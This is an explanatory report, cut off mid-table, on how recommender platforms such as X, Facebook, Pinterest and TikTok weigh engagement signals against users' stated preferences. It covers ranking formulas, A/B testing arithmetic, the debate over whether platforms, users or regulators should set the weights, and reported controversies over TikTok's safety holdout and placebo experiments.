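# Who should set the trade-off between engagement and user-stated preferences in recommenders: platforms, users, or regulators

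## What is the trade-off between engagement and stated preferences, and where is it set?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person who has not searched for them. Examples include the software behind the Instagram feed, the suggested videos on YouTube and the row of products that a web shop shows under the item a customer is viewing. Large platforms could hardly do without recommender systems. Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked on Instagram's policies at the time, estimated in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* that watching everything on YouTube would take more than 17,000 years. They also wrote that Instagram introduced a ranked feed because people were missing 70 percent of the posts in their feeds, including almost half of those from close connections.

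A platform can judge what a person wants from what they do or from what they say, but the two often disagree, so somebody has to decide how much each should count. Mostly the platforms decide, with the help of A/B tests (experiments that give randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compare the results), and users have no say. Platforms could give users a say, or regulators could take part of the decision away from both. The argument over who should decide is largely about a few numbers in a formula, and it is hard to follow without seeing that formula.

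### What people do and what people say

Engagement is any action a user takes on an item. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a day-long workshop with staff from seven large platforms, counts clicks, likes, comments and reposts as engagement, along with time spent watching or lingering. From engagement a platform infers a revealed preference, which is what a person seems to want based on what they do. For example, if someone watches four videos of kitchen accidents to the end, the platform infers that they like such videos, even if they would say otherwise. A stated preference is what a person says they want, in a survey answer, a setting or a written request.

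Platforms already collect stated preferences. Facebook asks people whether a post was worth their time, and YouTube asks them to rate videos from one to five stars. According to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, Instagram users can select "Not Interested" on a post or use the Tune Your Algorithm feature to name kinds of content they want more or less of.

The like button has features of both engagement and stated preferences. Cunningham and colleagues class it as engagement because other people can see a like and because liking a post does not directly set what the feed will show, though tapping the button feels like making a statement. Likes are also vague. A person who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys might care about the awards, the artist, or the dress.

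Engagement can also be misleading for simpler reasons. Arcamona and colleagues point out that a person may engage with a post and then say in a survey that it was not worth their time, or may engage only to show a friend they saw it. People also reply to posts that annoy them. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of X in which people were more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with.

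Survey answers can also mislead, and clicks still carry some information about what users want. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that five-point scales rarely produce anything but a 4 or a 5, and that small changes in wording change the answers. Stated preferences are also scarce. Nobody writes down everything they like, so a recommender that relied only on requests would have no information to use most of the time. The usual question is therefore how much weight to give each kind of evidence, and hardly anyone proposes discarding either.

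### From a few thousand posts to one list

X (formerly Twitter) is the easiest place to see how a recommender works. In August 2026 it published its ranking code and weights, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walkthrough of that code, traces what happens when someone opens the feed.

X retrieves a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some that a model picks from everyone else's. For each candidate, a model then makes about sixty predictions, such as how likely the person is to like the post, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it, and how many seconds they will spend on it. X multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results to get the post's score. It then makes some adjustments. For example, a second post by the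 same author keeps only 62.5 percent of its score. X selects the top 50 posts and shows 35, keeping the other 15 to replace posts that later checks remove.

Leaving the adjustments aside, the ranking score is

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_k w_k\, f_k(u,i)$$

Here $u$ is the user, $i$ is the item, and $w_k$ is the weight on the signal $f_k(u,i)$. Each signal is usually the predicted probability that the user will take a particular action on the item. Some signals don't depend on the user, such as an estimate of how toxic a post is, so the sum is never pure engagement. Cunningham and colleagues note that real systems often have hundreds of extra terms.

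X's formula multiplies the weight of each action by the predicted chance that the viewer will take it. In August X gave a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, and a tap on "not interested" −43.2. Suppose the model predicts a 10 percent chance that a person will like a post, a 1 percent chance of a reply and a 0.1 percent chance of "not interested". The like adds 0.05 to the score, the reply adds 0.05, and "not interested" subtracts about 0.043. Rare actions need large weights to have a noticeable effect. The formula does not count reports that other people have already made, so one report (weight −234) does not cancel 468 likes, contrary to a claim made when the code came out.

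Stated preferences are already in the sum, then, since "not interested" is one. The web page *Instagram Explore* gives a similar formula for Instagram, with a minus sign in front of the predicted chance that a person will ask to see less. But a button like that is a blunt way of saying what one wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, a method for steering a recommender with written requests that they tried out on films, add a term for the request itself:

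$$\text{score}(u,i,r)=\sum_k w_k\, f_k(u,i)+w\,v(u,i,r)$$

The new variable $r$ is the request, for example "I want to see posts that are funny and witty but not mean". The function $v(u,i,r)$ is the predicted fit, meaning how satisfied user $u$ would be with item $i$ given that request. The trade-off weight is $w$. At $w=0$ the request has no effect. As $w$ grows, the request counts for more, until engagement only decides the order of items that fit the request about equally well.

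The fit $v$ is an estimate, as is the chance of a like. In CTRL-Rec, a language model judges how well films match requests, and a model that needs less compute learns to imitate those judgments. Such predictions can be weak. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predicted survey answers typically correlate with the real ones at about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect. When $v$ is a poor estimate, even a large $w$ gives people very little of what they asked for.

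### Two posts

For example, a recommender might have two candidate posts for a user who has asked for posts that teach them something. Post A is a quarrel that scores 0.8 for engagement and 0.1 for fit with the user's stated preference. Post B is a long explanation of how tides work that scores 0.5 for engagement and 0.9 for fit.

| Trade-off weight $w$ | Post A: $0.8+0.1w$ | Post B: $0.5+0.9w$ | First in the feed |
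|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.68 | A |
| 0.375 | 0.8375 | 0.8375 | tie |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.40 | B |

Item A, about a quarrel, leads by 0.3 on engagement, and item B, about tides, leads by 0.8 on fit with the user's stated preferences. If $w$ is the weight on fit, the two items tie when $0.8w=0.3$, so $w=0.375$. The recommender shows the quarrel first when $w$ is below that value and the tides first when it is above.

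The data don't determine $w$. The 0.8 and the 0.5 come from the user's past behaviour, and the 0.1 and the 0.9 come from the request. More clicks would make those four numbers more precise but wouldn't settle whether $w$ should be 0.3 or 0.4. A platform can pick a goal, such as retention (whether users keep coming back), and look for the weights that best achieve it. The data then help set the weights, but the main decision is which goal to pick. Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to estimate the best weights, even when retention is the agreed goal. Experiments have to be large and long, so a platform can test only a small part of the possible combinations, and records of ordinary use don't separate the effect of the ranking from differences between users.

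The value 0.375 also depends on the platform's scoring method. If the platform doubled all its engagement scores, the feed without requests would stay the same, but B would need $w$ above 0.75 to come first. Carroll and colleagues found that adding the raw scores worked worse than ranking all the films on each measure separately and combining the two ranks. With only A and B in the pool, that method flips the order at $w=1$. A law requiring that "stated preferences must count for at least 0.4" would therefore have no definite meaning unless the scoring method were also fixed.

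### Five decisions

"Setting the trade-off" sounds like picking $w$. In practice it covers at least five decisions, and different parties could take them.

Someone has to decide which signals to include in the sum. In 2021 Facebook stopped using two engagement signals, predicted comments and shares, to move political posts up the feed. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already using predicted survey answers. Someone also has to choose the survey questions, since "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" get different answers.

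The default weight applies to users who don't choose one. On most platforms that is nearly everybody, because at most a few percent of users touch any ranking control other than following accounts. The default can change often. Peter Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* tracks the weight on "not interested" through successive releases of X's code, in which it changed four times, from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72. Whether "not interested" now counts for more depends on what it is compared with, because the weight on a like also rose, from 0.5 in the August code to 0.708 in Mick's reading, while the weight on a copied link stayed at 20. In size, the "not interested" weight fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times, but rose from about 2.2 times the weight of a copied link to about 2.8 times.

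A third decision is how far a user may move the weight. Carroll and colleagues remark that platforms could easily let users choose the trade-off themselves. A slider would do this, but if it stopped at 0.3, the user in the example could push it all the way up and still get the quarrel first. If it had no upper limit, a request could outweigh everything else in the sum, including the terms that hold back spam or abuse. There are legitimate reasons for a limit, but a limit also makes it easy to offer a control that does nothing.

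How long a user's instruction applies is separate from how much weight it gets. Carroll and colleagues allow for requests that apply once, standing requests ("Never recommend me war movies") and conditional ones, such as no political content after 8pm. According to Meta's page on Instagram Explore, the system attempts to filter out similar content "in the future" after a user taps "Not Interested", but that phrase doesn't specify a duration. Longer is not always better, because an old request could become outdated, much as the new parents described by Arcamona and colleagues keep getting baby content after they have lost interest in it.

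The last decision is who can check how the trade-off is set. X's release of August 2026 went further than most, and its vice president of product said that outsiders could run the ranker themselves. But Mick could not confirm that a new rule against posts that fish for replies was live, because the final switch is missing from the public code. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* noted that an X release covering only part of the code lacked the training data and the final model, without which nobody can tell how good the predictions are. Published weights can still help outsiders check a company's claims. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, saying that X gave predicted replies on friends' posts "a 15x boost" to reduce ragebait. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes what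 looks like the same change in the code, but there X adds 15 to a base weight of 5, which makes the weight four times its usual size rather than fifteen.

Platforms take nearly all of these decisions at present. Each of the three parties could take some part in every one of them:

| Decision | Platforms could | Users could | Regulators could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which signals enter | build, add and drop predictions | supply the answers and requests that the predictions rest on | require a signal or ban one |
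| The default weight | pick one number for everybody | choose it only as a group, for example by a vote | set a floor or a ceiling, once they have fixed a scale |
| The range a user may move it in | build the control and fix its ends | pick a point inside the range | require a minimum range |
| How long an instruction holds | store it, let it fade or delete it | say how long they mean it to last | require platforms to keep it until the user changes it |
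| Who can check | publish weights, code and test results | compare their own feed with what they asked for | demand records and send in auditors |

Whoever controls the decision in one row can undo a decision in another. A regulator might require a slider, and a platform might then cap it at 0.3 or reset it every time the user closes the app. A user might set the slider to its maximum and see no benefit because the predictions of fit are bad. Without some way to check, the user could not tell whether the predictions were bad or the platform had ignored the request.

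## How do platforms set the weights through A/B tests?

The weights a platform chooses through A/B tests depend heavily on what the testing team counts as a good result and how long it waits before measuring it.

### From a proposal to a launch

Suppose a team at a social network wants to raise the weight on replies from 5 to 7. The team usually starts by re-ranking past feeds to see how much would change. It then runs an A/B test, in which software randomly assigns users to two groups. For one to two weeks, one group gets feeds with a weight of 7 while the other stays at 5. Users in both groups typically aren't told about the test. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the weight.

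The team then compares the groups on its launch metrics, which might be clicks, impressions (how many items appeared on people's screens) and some measure of quality, such as how many impressions went to posts that break the rules. The results are often mixed. For example, replies might rise by 2 percent and reports of abuse by 1 percent, while time spent doesn't change. Somebody has to decide whether that is a good trade, because a statistical test can't make that judgment. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem from inside Pinterest, a site where people collect images. Decision makers there choose between competing results without a clear view of which other trade-offs were possible, and going from idea to launch often takes weeks to months.

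If the team launches the change, everyone gets it except a small holdout group, from which the platform withholds the team's new features for another six to twelve months. Comparing that group with everyone else shows the total effect of the team's work, including effects that take longer than two weeks to appear.

### Four levels of objective

People often say that platforms "maximise engagement", which could mean several things. The workshop behind the paper by Cunningham and colleagues brought together 18 people from seven platforms, three universities and one institute, with former employees of an eighth platform among them. They spent eight hours on a list of 20 propositions about ranking. Much of the paper therefore rests on what insiders were willing to tell each other, though the authors add public evidence where they can find it. They separate four levels at which a platform can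 pursue a metric:

| Level | What the platform uses it for | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal ("topline") | Targets for a team or the whole company | Daily active users, revenue, share of impressions that go to rule-breaking posts |
| Holdback | Team goals over 6–12 months, measured against a holdout group | Change in impressions, daily active users, quality |
| Launch | Deciding whether to ship one change after 1–2 weeks | Change in clicks, impressions, quality |
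| Value function | Scoring each item when someone opens the feed | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

The goals at these levels can conflict without anyone planning it. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, wrote that executives care most about long-run retention and would give up a lot of engagement to increase it. They would even accept a short-term fall in daily users if someone could show with confidence that it would lead to a long-term gain. But individual teams often get targets for short-term engagement, mainly because it is easier to measure.

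The trade-off weight $w$ is part of the value function. A platform could add predicted survey answers to the ranking score, give them a large weight, and still judge every launch by clicks. Each later test would then favour proposals to reduce that weight slightly. To protect stated preferences for long, the platform would also have to count them when deciding what to launch, or at a higher level.

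### Two weeks, three months, two years

YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos that its software classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5 percent. A team with a watch-time target and a three-week deadline would have dropped the idea. But by three months, according to a YouTube executive's account cited by Cunningham and colleagues, watch time had recovered and risen above the holdout group's.

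Facebook ran roughly the reverse experiment, giving a random group of users a ranking score with fewer quality terms, so that clickbait and ad-heavy pages lost less of their rank. After one month these users were more active by most measures, with impressions up by around 0.4 percent. After two years they were less active than other users. If Facebook had judged by the first month's results, it would have concluded that its quality terms reduced user activity.

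A likely explanation is that people take time to learn which content disappoints them. Cunningham compares ranking by engagement to selling apples by looks alone, which would fill shops with beautiful, tasteless apples. A reader clicks on a misleading headline today, is disappointed, and later opens the app less often.

Two cases don't establish how often short tests mislead, especially since people tend to remember and retell cases like these. Cunningham observes that many ranking changes move engagement and retention in the same direction in both the short and long run. For those changes, a two-week test is enough to get the right answer.

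A longer test estimates retention better, but retention is still the company's goal and may not be the user's. Cunningham separates low-quality content, which tends to drive people away eventually, from sensitive content such as abuse, nudity and hyper-partisan politics. When platforms demote sensitive content, retention often falls. Somebody who has asked for fewer political fights might keep coming back for them anyway, and their return would count as a success even in a two-year test.

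### Why clicks are easier to measure than satisfaction

Suppose a platform did want to judge its launches by what users say. It would run into a problem of arithmetic.

Let $n$ be the number of answers in each group, and let $d$ be the true difference in average satisfaction between the groups, in standard deviations. The difference that the team measures will vary by chance, with a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$. For an 80 percent chance of a result that passes the usual 5 percent significance test, the true difference has to be about $1.96+0.84=2.80$ standard errors. So

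$$d = 2.80\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad n=\frac{2\times 2.80^2}{d^2}\approx\frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

For a shift of 0.01 standard deviations, $n$ is about 157,000. If ratings on a five-star scale have a standard deviation of one star, a shift of this size is equivalent to one respondent in a hundred giving one more star. Such small shifts still matter to a platform that launches hundreds of changes a year, because they add up.

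Every user in the test has a click count, even if it is zero, so 157,000 users per group are enough for clicks. Surveys are different because most people ignore them. If 1 percent answer (an assumed rate, for illustration), the platform needs 15.7 million users per group to collect the same 157,000 answers. Retention effects can easily be ten times smaller, and a shift a tenth of the size takes a hundred times as many people:

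| Metric | Share of users who supply a number | Users per group for 0.01 SD | Users per group for 0.001 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100% | 157,000 | 15.7 million |
| Survey answers | 1% (assumed) | 15.7 million | 1.57 billion |

If each user is in only one test at a time, a platform with 100 million users could run about 318 click tests at once at the 0.01 level, or three survey tests.

The team will probably size the test for clicks and look at the survey answers as well. With 157,000 users per group, it gets about 1,570 answers from each. If the new weights lowered satisfaction by 0.05 standard deviations, five times the smallest shift in clicks the test can reliably detect, the test would miss the drop about seven times in ten. When that happened, the launch report would show a clear gain in clicks and "no significant change" in satisfaction, and a reviewer could easily take that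 to mean the new weights did no harm.

The workshop participants' experience fits this. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes can alter how often users report experiences such as harassment, but seldom change satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. Ranking may barely affect satisfaction, or the experiments may be too small, and we can't tell which from the arithmetic above.

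A platform can get around the shortage by testing on predicted answers, which exist for every user. But the test then measures changes in the predictions, so a ranking that favours items the model overrates will look like an improvement.

### Why nobody knows the best weights

Even for retention, platforms find weights by trial and error. If each of the roughly sixty predictions in X's ranker had only two candidate weights, there would be $2^{60}$ combinations, more than a billion billion. Teams have to start from their existing weights and adjust a few at a time, so the current weights depend partly on which changes they happened to try.

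Records of past behavior give more precise estimates than experiments do, but they can mislead. People who write long comments may come back every day because they were already keen, so promoting posts that attract long comments wouldn't necessarily make anyone else keen. No one can directly observe an item's "retentiveness", Cunningham's term for how much seeing the item causes a person to return.

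Workshop participants had rules of thumb instead. Actions that take more time or effort tend to matter more for retention, so a long comment should count for more than a short one. The same goes for actions that show intent, such as bookmarking a post. The best-known example is YouTube's switch in 2012 from maximising clicks to maximising a mix of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run.

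The weights also become outdated. Zhou and colleagues point out that engineers frequently update the prediction models but may leave the weights unchanged for long periods. If a new model predicts twice as many replies as the old one, replies count twice as much in the ranking even though their weight is the same.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" (exchanges between people, especially friends and family) over passive watching. Mark Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The change was an attempt to rank posts by something better than clicks, and it is the most thoroughly documented case of a reweighting that went wrong.

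*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, *Wall Street Journal*, 2021) used leaked documents to describe Facebook's point system. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned thirty. Multipliers then raised or lowered the points depending on whether the interaction was between friends, members of the same group or strangers.

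A long comment takes more effort than a like, so the scheme fit the rule of thumb about active engagement, but it also rewarded any post that started an argument. According to Hagey and Horwitz, Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage because it now reached more people. One party in Poland told the company that its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to about 80 percent negative, and blamed the change in ranking. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades and that a ranking change was not their source. The parties' testimony can't show how much of the anger the new weights caused, since parties have reason to blame the algorithm for their own tone.

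An ordinary A/B test would have been unlikely to detect this. If only 1 percent of users get new weights, no party rewrites its posts for them. Authors adapt after the full launch, and by then the holdout group is reading their adapted posts too. Cunningham and colleagues make the related point that experiments with chronological feeds measured effects on viewers but not on producers or peers.

Facebook undid parts of the scheme in stages. *Five Points for Anger, One for a "Like"* (Merrill and Oremus, *Washington Post*, 2021) reports that Facebook cut the weight of the angry emoji from five likes to four in 2018 and to zero in September 2020. Company data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their activity on Facebook did not change. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts.

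One reason it took so long is that meaningful social interactions had become a target as well as a set of weights. Hagey and Horwitz report that when staff proposed in 2020 to extend a fix beyond political and health posts, Zuckerberg was unwilling to launch anything that would materially lower that metric. A change that might have served users better therefore had to be tested first against a metric that was supposed to represent their well-being.

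### How Pinterest and X set weights in 2026

Pinterest has automated much of the process. The system that Zhou and colleagues describe uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own choices, to pick new weights every time somebody opens the home feed. It keeps all weights fixed except the two that contribute most to the ranking score. One is on saves, when a user keeps an image (a "Pin") on a board. The other is on impressions of related Pins, which Pinterest displays alongside a Pin.

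Each of the two weights can take seven values, which makes 49 pairs. Pinterest first applied pairs at random to some of its traffic and recorded what happened. A model then learned to estimate, for a given user, device and time, how likely each pair is to produce at least one save and at least one related impression. Calling these estimates $Q_{\text{save}}$ and $Q_{\text{related}}$, the system picks the pair $a$ with the highest value of

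$$\alpha\,Q_{\text{related}}(s,a)+(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{save}}(s,a)$$

where $s$ is the situation and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that Pinterest's staff choose. With invented numbers, suppose one pair gives a 30 percent chance of a related impression and a 10 percent chance of a save, and another gives 24 and 12 percent. The two tie at $\alpha=0.25$. Above that the system uses the first pair, and below it the second.

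To choose $\alpha$, staff run the trained model on recorded traffic with many values and estimate how saves and related impressions would change. They discard any setting that another beats on both measures. The remaining settings form a Pareto frontier, along which more of one measure means less of the other. Staff pick a few points on it for A/B tests, then deploy one by changing the configuration, without retraining the model. In online tests, the system raised "successful sessions", a core engagement measure at Pinterest, by 0.13 percent.

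This is an improvement in one respect, because the people who decide can see a curve of what is possible instead of comparing the two or three versions someone had built. But both axes of the curve measure engagement, and the system learns only from what happens during the current request, so it isn't trained on the delayed effects that YouTube and Facebook found. Zhou and colleagues write that the framework can tune any set of weights. A third axis for survey answers would be possible in principle, but the software would need answers for many requests under each combination of weights, and answers are scarce.

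Personal weights also make the decision harder for outsiders to see. Pinterest could no longer publish one table of weights for everybody, because two of the largest weights change between requests. The closest thing to a single setting is $\alpha$, which staff choose to suit current business priorities.

X still uses a table of weights, and outsiders can read it. In 2023, X, then called Twitter, released code and became the first major social media platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics noted that a like then counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets, or 54 likes. In January 2026, Elon Musk promised to publish the code every four weeks with notes on what had changed (PPC Land, 2026). X published the working weights on 13 August, and copying a link counts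 forty times as much as a like, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*.

In the August code, a reply counted as much as ten likes, down from 54. The platform seems to value replies much less than before, although the models that predict replies have changed too, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

The weights alone don't show why a platform chose them. X could have cut the weight on replies because a long test showed that quarrels drive people away, because a short test showed more time spent, or because an executive disliked the replies. The Knight First Amendment Institute ran into this problem in 2023 when it tried to work out how much extra reach paying Twitter subscribers got. It concluded that only Twitter could know, and only if Twitter had run the A/B test. To judge how a platform sets its weights, outsiders would also need the test results,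 including those for versions that never launched.

### What voice users have

Users influence the weights because their behaviour decides which version wins an A/B test. Unlike voters, they don't know that they are influencing a decision or what the options are, and some users' behaviour counts far more than others'.

Cunningham and colleagues note that a small fraction of users commonly accounts for most engagement. Suppose ten users click 50 times a day and ninety click twice, so the ten heavy users supply 500 of the 680 daily clicks. If new weights raise the heavy users' clicks by 5 percent and lower everyone else's by 10 percent, the total rises by 7 clicks, or about 1 percent. A platform that judges the test by total clicks would ship the change, even though 90 of the 100 users click less. Counting daily active users is fairer, because each person counts once a day, but it still leaves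 out anyone who quit the platform before the test began.

Surveys give people a more direct say, but the platform chooses the questions. Cunningham describes how platforms try several wordings and choose the one whose answers match their internal measures of quality and sensitivity. He thinks this is how they arrive at awkward questions like "Is this good for the world?" The method is a reasonable way to find bad content, but it is circular as a way of asking people what they want, because the platform keeps the question whose answers it already agrees with.

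Cunningham also explains that a platform might want it this way because companies are nervous about appearing to judge content. In 2020 Facebook told its News Feed engineers to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality" and to speak only of user preferences. So when a platform says a change reflects what users want, it may have made the change for other reasons.

### The TikTok holdout

The question of consent became much more pressing on 4 August 2026, when *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported on a confidential TikTok document. In 2021 TikTok had developed a recommender change meant to stop people from getting one video after another on subjects such as sadness, loneliness and extreme dieting. According to the *Businessweek* reporter's follow-up, *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026), TikTok switched the safeguard off for a control group of 10 percent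 of its American users, about 15 million people, including minors. One was a 16-year-old boy whom the software selected on 25 January 2022. He died by suicide the next month, after his account had received thousands of videos about hopelessness and suicide.

Nobody can say from one case whether the safeguard would have changed what happened. TikTok told Congress in 2023 that it did not believe use of the platform had caused users to take their own lives. The dispute over the experiment is about whether the company should have withheld the safeguard, from whom, and for what purpose, and it doesn't depend on whether the safeguard would have made a difference in this case.

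TikTok says the test was routine and that it has since refined its testing, according to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*. In a court filing quoted in Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026), the company confirmed that some traffic in its tests may continue to get "the original experience", but denied that this makes the platform less safe for those users.

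The argument for holdouts is serious because, without a comparison group, neither a platform nor a regulator can tell a working safeguard from a useless one. Many safeguards sound sensible but do nothing, and some backfire. The people in the holdout also got the same feed that everyone had been getting until then. If TikTok had instead tried the safeguard on only 10 percent of users, far more people would have gone without it, though probably fewer would have objected. Even Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, who called the decision "depraved", granted in a letter of 19 August that testing for effectiveness is common practice (U.S. Senate, 2026).

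The senators complained that TikTok seemed fixated on whether the safeguard would reduce engagement, and that it never told the public about the control group. TikTok had announced in December 2021 that it was testing ways to break up clusters of potentially harmful videos, but it didn't mention that some users would not get the safeguard. The quotations from the internal document support the complaint about engagement. The document describes the decision as a "delicate balance" between keeping people safe and being able to measure how the safeguard changed the number of people who use TikTok each day.

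The formula for sample sizes helps explain why the group was so large. If the safeguard worked, it should have made a large difference to how many distressing videos people saw in a row. About 1,600 users per group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. Comparing 15 million people with the other 135 million makes it possible to detect a shift of about 0.0008 standard deviations, while a group of 1 percent would allow detection of about 0.0023. If 60 percent of users open the app on a given day (again an assumption), the extra 13.5 million people would let TikTok detect a change in that share of 0.04 percentage points instead of 0.11. A very large group might also help in studying rare outcomes such as self-harm, but the passages that journalists have quoted give daily use and "core metrics" as the reason.

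TikTok's own reviewers seem to have reached a similar view. Their March 2023 document recommended a control group of under 1 percent and a seven-day test, whereas the original had run for up to a year. A former leader on TikTok's trust and safety team told Bloomberg that the original group was too large and that the test should have excluded minors and content such as videos about suicide.

A seven-day test leaves the control group without the safeguard for much less time, but it can miss benefits that take longer to appear. YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos still looked like a loss after three weeks. If a safeguard must be shown not to hurt daily use, a one-week test could lead a platform to reject one that would have made up for an early loss in use by the third month. A platform could instead decide beforehand to launch a safeguard if it reduces harmful exposure, whatever its effect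 on retention. It would then need only a small, short test. The senators asked TikTok whether it had ever dropped or significantly changed a safety feature because of its effect on engagement, and the answer matters more than the size of any one holdout.

Another set of tests concerns stated preferences more directly. In allegations that a court unsealed on 7 October 2026, New York's attorney general accuses TikTok of giving some users a fake version of "Algo Refresh", a tool for resetting one's recommendations. Novak Jones (2026) reports in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* that thousands of people in 2023, including teenagers and children, chose the reset and believed they had it, while their feeds stayed the same. TikTok allegedly compared them with users who got the working version, to study time on the app and advertising revenue. TikTok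 has broadly denied New York's allegations and says that, like most companies, it regularly tests features to see how they work in the real world.

The placebo group had a statistical purpose. People who ask for a reset differ from people who don't, most obviously in being unhappy with their feeds, so the cleanest comparison includes only people who pressed the button. But all of them had asked for a reset, and the placebo group didn't get one. According to the lawsuit, a TikTok product manager objected at the time that the feature was about transparency and control and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that". TikTok could have made much the same comparison honestly by telling a random half of the people who pressed the button that their reset would start in a week.

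## How far does what people click on differ from what they say they want?

How a platform weighs engagement against stated preferences matters more the further people's clicks differ from what they say they want. If the two mostly matched, ranking by either would put much the same posts at the top. A simple model explains how a gap can arise even on a platform with good intentions, and a few researchers have tried to measure it.

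### Chips and salad

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with a party guest who sits next to a bowl of potato chips and eats nearly all of them without thinking much about it. The host can't tell from this whether to refill the bowl, because the guest may love chips or may be hoping the host will move them away. An empty salad bowl would be much safer evidence that the guest wants more.

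Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants its users to be happy, and they leave out advertising and profit. In their model, the platform goes wrong only because it sees what users do and mistakes that for what they want.

In the model, a user views one item after another, and two "selves" share control. The reflective self gets an average value of $\bar v$ from each item while it is still interested. For every item viewed, it also gives up $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, it wants to continue with probability $q$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's span. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. With probability $p$, which they call the content's moreishness, the item appeals to it and the user automatically moves on to the next one, whatever the reflective self wants.

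The user wants $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and each of them brings a net gain of $\bar v-W$. After that the reflective self has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This adds $p/(1-p)$ unwanted items on average, each of which costs $W$ and gives nothing back. If $S$ is the user's utility and $T$ the number of items viewed, then

$$E[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}\qquad\text{and}\qquad E[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

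The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, based on how sessions tend to go. If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away, and engagement and utility are both zero.

Suppose an average item is worth 3, the alternative is worth 1, and $q$ is 0.8, so that the user wants five items. The platform can observe $T$ but not $S$, and it tries out more and more moreish content:

| Moreishness $p$ | Items wanted | Items viewed | User's utility |
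|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 5 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

A platform that judged its A/B tests by session length would approve every step down this table except the last. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing the platform can change, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero utility, no better off than if they were doing something else. If the platform goes any further, the user quits "cold turkey" after a long period of rising engagement.

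The platform can't tell from session length whether users wanted the items they saw. Suppose a change to the ranking doubles the session from five items to ten. If the change raised the span $q$ from 0.8 to 0.9, the user wanted all ten items, and utility doubles from 10 to 20. If it instead raised $p$ from 0 to 5/6, the user wanted only five of the ten items, and utility falls from 10 to 5. The platform's records would show ten items either way. A well-meaning outsider who built a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed by past behaviour would have the same problem.

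Maximising engagement can still come close to the best result for the user if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when it goes wrong, the most engaging content is either more moreish than the content that would be best for the user, or has a longer span but less value per item. A long series of instructional videos has the second problem if one short video would have been enough. More moreish content can also be more valuable to the user, since a series that is hard to stop watching is often a good one.

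To spot trouble, a platform could ask people how long they had meant to stay, or check whether satisfaction falls as sessions get longer. It could also count how many people open the app, because in the model only the reflective self makes that decision. This is a reason to judge A/B tests by retention rather than clicks, but retention is a crude measure. The user in the table keeps opening the app while their utility falls from 10 to 1. Real people also open apps out of habit, which the model leaves out.

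### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

The model shows that a gap is possible but not how large it is. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap among 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking had selected for each person, and covered the page so they couldn't see the tweets yet. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed.

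Participants then went through the roughly twenty tweets in random order. For each one they said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it ("yes", "indifferent" or "no"), what emotions the author was expressing and how it made them feel. More than half took part more than once, which gave 1,730 sets of answers. The table shows how the engagement timeline differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations:

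| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
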